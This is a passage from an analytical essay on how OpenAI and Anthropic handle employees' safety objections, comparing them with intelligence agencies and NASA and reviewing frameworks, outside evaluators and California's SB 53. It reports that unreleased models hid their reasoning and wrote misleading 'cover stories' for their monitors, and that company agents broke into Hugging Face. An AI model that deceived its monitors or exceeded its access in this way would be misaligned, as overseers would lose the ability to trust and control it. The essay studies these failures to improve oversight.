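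If a test is too poor to show that a model is dangerous, it usually cannot show that the model is safe either. A leader who rejects an objection because the evidence is weak is therefore relying on something other than the test results, such as an earlier belief that models of this kind are harmless or a judgement that delay would be too damaging. Poor information explains the doubt about a model's safety, but it does not explain why a company would release the model while that doubt remains.

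### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported a much wider disagreement. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

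The number of sources is limited evidence. The sources may have been describing the same few tests or repeating what colleagues had told them, in which case their agreement adds little. Some worked outside the companies, and staff who think the models are safe have less reason to contact a reporter. However, the sources described specific behaviour that OpenAI had partly acknowledged in public, so their word is not the only evidence for the report.

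The companies did not deny the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

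OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published less than a week earlier, on 18 November, gave the company's own account of how it controls such models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises it in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI said that it had rebuilt its research systems since July and now required stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, even though this slowed releases. It also said that it had halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the incident of 20 September.

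On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in an essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports their claim that the September halt hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They also complained that OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

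These statements make the simplest version of the preconception explanation hard to apply. Zeira thought war unlikely and Rush thought his hull was sound, but Altman and Amodei say in public that their own products could become uncontrollable. If they mean it, they and their worried employees largely agree about the danger and disagree about what to do. The leaders may have a different preconception, such as that a less careful rival would take over if they stopped. That belief would lead them to reject calls for a halt, however good the evidence about their own models. The belief may be true, but according to the essay the leaders have poor information about it.

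Leaders could have made the same decisions for commercial reasons, without any false belief. Both companies need to sell new models, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. Its share price dipped below the offer price on the day the Axios report appeared (IBTimes UK, 2026). A leader who understands a warning but releases the model anyway, for money, has not missed the warning. Distinguishing this motive from a sincere belief that the risk is acceptable would require records of what leaders said to one another before they decided, and very few are public.

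### The objections that came to nothing

Nobody has published a count of how often employees of AI companies raise safety objections, or how often these prove unfounded. The fear about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a rare documented example of an unfounded objection, and it became public in a profile that made the company look careful. Reporters looked for ignored warnings at OpenAI after its agents had broken into another company. If OpenAI's executives had received 50 similar emails about other dangers that never appeared, their reply to the two employees would look less negligent, though answering a question about monitoring with a release date would still be odd.

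The companies also have mixed motives for talking about danger. Sceptics told Bloomberg Businessweek that such talk may make the technology seem more powerful than it is. A company that publicises a warning it heeded can therefore look both responsible and advanced, which is a reason to be cautious about the cases in which warnings changed a decision. There is less reason to doubt OpenAI's admissions about May and June 2026 on these grounds, because they made the company look careless and state attorneys general could use them against it.

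Lawsuits may reveal more of the record. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These are allegations, and even a correct count would not show how many of the incidents anyone had warned about. To find that out, someone would have to review OpenAI's internal reports and alerts, including those about tests that ended without incident.

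## Rules for handling dissent

Most known objections inside AI companies became public only through leaks or inquiries prompted by incidents. Rules for handling dissent are meant to get an objection to someone who can act on it before a leak or an incident. Intelligence agencies and NASA wrote such rules after their own disasters, and some of those rules have a track record. The AI companies' rules are newer and have been tested only a few times.

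### Israel's official sceptics

After the 1973 war, Aman created a small unit to argue against its own prevailing assessments. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit's papers go directly to the chief of Aman and the country's main decision-makers, according to a 2007 Brookings Institution paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division. This gets its alternative views past officers like the one who held back Siman-Tov's papers. The unit's founders assumed that preconceptions were the problem and that the evidence was good enough for a fresh reader to see the danger.

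In September 2023 the unit's head raised the danger from Hamas with Haliva, as the unit's role required, but no alert followed. The unit could only criticise assessments. It had no power to order more collection on Gaza or move a battalion, and a chief who heard its criticism did not have to act on it.

One correct warning does not show that the unit was usually worth listening to, and nobody has published a count of its mistaken warnings. Experiments suggest that appointing a critic is better than having none, but less effective than having a critic who sincerely disagrees. The unit might have more influence if whoever received each of its papers had to reply in writing and say what evidence would change their mind.

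### Dissents and standards in American intelligence

American agencies that disagree with a National Intelligence Estimate can record their dissent in it. This helps at the politics stage, because a leader who sees the disagreement will not mistake a majority view for a consensus. The rule depends on a receptive leader who lacks information, so it fails if the leader does not read the dissent.

That happened with the Iraq estimate of October 2002. The State Department's doubts about a claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were in an annex. In July 2003 a senior White House official told reporters that neither President Bush nor Rice had read all of the document's 90 or so pages. The CIA's public version mentioned that "some" specialists thought the aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not identify them, so readers could not tell that they included the government's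 own specialists.

After the intelligence failures over Iraq and the September 2001 attacks, Congress required common standards for analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A 2015 revision also gave numerical meanings to words of probability. These rules apply to analysis and address both explanations, because they expose weak evidence as well as hidden beliefs.

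Modest evidence supports such standards, because the Dutch trainees who followed similar rules more closely tended to make better forecasts. But an analyst can comply with every standard and still be wrong. American agencies working under the directive foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. The probability words are also too broad for some decisions. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so a leader who would act at 10% or above would not know whether to act.

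### NASA's route for appeals

Before Challenger, the manager responsible for the boosters could waive the constraint that was supposed to stop them flying. After Columbia, investigators recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements and waivers to an independent authority with no responsibility for schedule or budget. NASA eventually divided this power among engineering, safety and medical officials who do not report to programme managers. It also created a formal route for dissent. People who cannot agree write down the facts and their reasons, and the dispute moves up one level at a time, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

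The rule applies at the process stage. It assumes that managers under schedule pressure may come to see a danger as normal, and may keep an objection from their superiors because they think they have dealt with it.

NASA's process for handling dissent had an early test in 2006. Before the shuttle's second flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might break off one part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and approved the launch. He reasoned that NASA might lose the shuttle to damage but not its crew, who could wait on the space station for rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision and did not appeal.

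The flight landed safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right. But the rule served its purpose, because Griffin, as the person with authority, knew of the objection, gave a reason for overruling it, and had a plan in case he was wrong. None of this was true of NASA's top officials in January 1986. In February 2009 managers went further and postponed a flight after reviewing a damaged valve for more than 13 hours.

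A formal dissent procedure helps only if somebody uses it, and signing a dissent is hard in a team where people treat each other badly. NASA had such a procedure when it prepared Starliner for its crewed flight, and the capsule still launched with known faults.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff report a model's test results to a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

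This ensures that somebody senior reads each evaluation. It works well if the chief executive is open-minded and needs better information. It gives much less protection if his beliefs are the problem, because he appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can decide without consulting them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The board is the real check, but nobody is obliged to tell it that the chief executive has overruled the group, and directors who hear of no dispute have little reason to ask for the papers.

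When a dispute about safety or security does reach OpenAI's directors, they have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission and not the financial interests of its stockholders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit corporation, describes this duty as one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing the conversion. In the decision model, this removes lost profit from the harm of a needless delay and so lowers the action threshold.

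The framework also depends on who prepares the evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a fault earlier, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But the signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in were scattered among several groups of staff, which is an argument for one team that sees everything.

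OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new version, and none seems to have followed by early December.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the versions in force during 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. Requiring a second person to agree makes it harder for one person's belief to settle the matter, provided the officer is willing to refuse. In the policy, Anthropic also promised staff an anonymous way to report violations.

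OpenAI's employees can also report suspected violations or raise concerns about how the company applies its framework. They may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. This is useful because an employee who sees only part of the evidence cannot tell whether a worry has already been answered. A reporting channel is a change to process, meant for people who have something to say but fear the consequences or don't know whom to tell. It would have done little for the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring, because the executives received their message and answered it.

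### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like its own staff's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can find evidence that the company has missed and publish it if leaders ignore it. The idea is based on the possibility that employees share their leaders' preconceptions or depend on those leaders too much to object.

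Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with four organisations; Apollo Research's is among the most detailed. The terms below come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

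| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | The company's internal messages on Slack |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

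Both arrangements are better than what came before. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

OpenAI's terms nevertheless fall short of Altman's promise. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter employees with unwelcome concerns. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

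The assessments also cover narrow subjects. METR had asked to study incidents inside OpenAI such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assessment there covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently over information they shared in an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals will make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

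Both companies choose their own evaluators. A company that wanted reassurance could choose lenient ones, and an evaluator that wanted to be invited back might soften its report. METR can at least publish its objections to Anthropic's redactions, which makes it harder for the company to suppress findings quietly.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A threshold set in advance commits a leader to a particular action if a test gives a particular result. The leader agrees to it before knowing which product it will delay, and so cannot later demand stronger proof just because the result is unwelcome, as NASA's managers did on the evening before the Challenger launch. The rule applies at the politics stage and guards against both fixed beliefs and commercial temptation. It works only if the leader does not control what the threshold means, how staff measure it or whether it stays in force.

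The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was about what a threshold meant. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability. For that level, a table in the *Preparedness Framework* lists the danger in one column and the required safeguards in another. The safeguards include protections against a misaligned model, one that works against its developers' intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column makes no exception for models that cannot work independently for long, but the danger column describes the danger from a misaligned model as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

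OpenAI based its defence on the column describing the danger, while the Midas Project, a watchdog group, based its accusation on the column listing safeguards. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since safeguards against a danger that requires autonomy are of little use when the model lacks it. But anyone who read only the list of requirements would have expected the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. The company therefore resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient.

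The measurement was also uncertain. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. A cautious company would have assumed that the model had this ability if it could not rule it out. OpenAI has since described doing this with other thresholds, and in August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached the Critical level for hacking.

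That August announcement shows that the threshold had some effect, because OpenAI reported a result that was bad for its business. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, and it began releasing Astra in September.

Anthropic's pause pledge failed in a different way. Since 2023 its policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This may be true, but it was as foreseeable in 2023 as in 2026. A promise that lasts only until competition makes it hard to keep does little to restrain a leader who is worried about competitors. The pledge did force Anthropic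 to change its position in public, where others could criticise it.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. The company reportedly said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident. Leaders can be cautious without a binding rule, but outsiders then cannot know in advance when they will be.

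OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause with stricter conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

If all companies shared the same thresholds, they would lose much of their excuse to cite competition. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds of ability. They suggested basing those thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify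 OpenAI's figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This partly stops companies from reinterpreting their own promises, since a court could decide what the words mean. But the law lets companies choose what to promise, which gives them an incentive to be vague.

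For example, in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It keeps similar levels of danger for hacking, but replaces the list of safeguards for each level with a promise of "appropriate" ones, and leaves the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold to "a holistic judgment". If the February dispute arose again, critics would find it harder to point to a specific commitment that the company had broken. The new document improves on informal practice in one respect, by requiring OpenAI to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

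SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

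The quarterly report to directors is the part most likely to matter at a company like OpenAI, because it reaches the board without the chief executive's cooperation. But the protection covers only some dissent. The testers who wanted more than a week with GPT-4o were not reporting a specific danger, and an outside research group such as METR is not among the recipients listed in the law. Engineers in other jobs have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal acts. No public record yet shows how often employees have used the new rules, but the attorney general must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027.

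Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits. An audit addresses process by checking whether a company did what it promised, and supporters of audits assume that the company's own account is unreliable. A yearly audit comes too late to affect most individual releases, since companies now release models every few months. It could still reveal a pattern, such as a chief executive overruling his advisers every time. Auditors would learn much more if companies had to record each objection and what happened to it.

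### One objection, step by step

The following procedure produces such a record. The example uses an imaginary company and invented numbers. The company plans to release a model on Monday, and on the Thursday before, an evaluator objects that the model may help novices make a dangerous toxin.

Before reading her evaluation, the chief executive writes down how likely he thinks it is that the model is dangerous in this way, and why. He puts it at 1%. He also writes down his judgement that a justified three-week delay would do 24 times as much good as a needless one would do harm, which makes his action threshold 1/(1 + 24), or 4%. If he set these figures after reading the objection, he could choose ones that allowed the release.

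He then reads the evaluation. He and the evaluator agree that a dangerous model would be three times as likely as a harmless one to produce her result, which raises his estimate to 2.9%, just below the threshold. A second evaluator supports her. If the second opinion rested on a separate test of equal quality, the ratios would multiply to 9, the estimate would rise to 8.3% and the company should delay. But the second evaluator read the same test records, so the second opinion adds no independent evidence and the estimate stays at 2.9%.

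Next he asks what result would change his mind. A laboratory can run a better test, which would flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A positive result would raise his estimate to about 20% and a negative one would lower it to 0.7%. He writes down that he will delay if the test is positive and release if it is negative. If he would release the model either way, the test would be pointless and he should admit that he is not basing his decision on the evidence.

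The test also needs a deadline. On these figures, the test is worth a little under half the harm of a needless three-week delay. If that harm grows evenly with time, the company should be willing to wait up to about ten days for the result. The laboratory needs six days, so he postpones the release by a week. He also decides now what to do if the laboratory is late, because otherwise whoever benefits from delay or haste will make that decision when it happens.

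Finally, someone other than the chief executive logs the objection, the estimates, the decision and the outcome. If the company releases the model, it checks after six months whether the harm appeared. If it holds the model back, the log should record what later tests showed. After a few dozen entries, the company could begin to see how often each evaluator objects to models that prove harmless and whether the chief executive's 1% estimates are too low.

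| Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Record the prior estimate | Indirect. Experiments on hindsight show that people misremember what they expected, but none tested this step on leaders receiving warnings |
| Name the result that would change the decision | Indirect. Danish councillors misread figures that conflicted with their views, and NASA's managers asked for proof that nobody could supply |
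| Check independence | Strong as arithmetic. Experiments also favour real disagreement over assigned disagreement |
| Set a deadline | Cases only, such as the extra week that Anthropic spent testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Log the outcome | Good evidence that forecasts can be scored, from Canadian analysts. None that a log makes leaders more receptive |

Nobody seems to have tested the five steps together. A company could do so by applying them to a randomly chosen half of its internal objections and handling the rest as usual. It could then compare how often later tests showed that it had made the wrong decision in each group.
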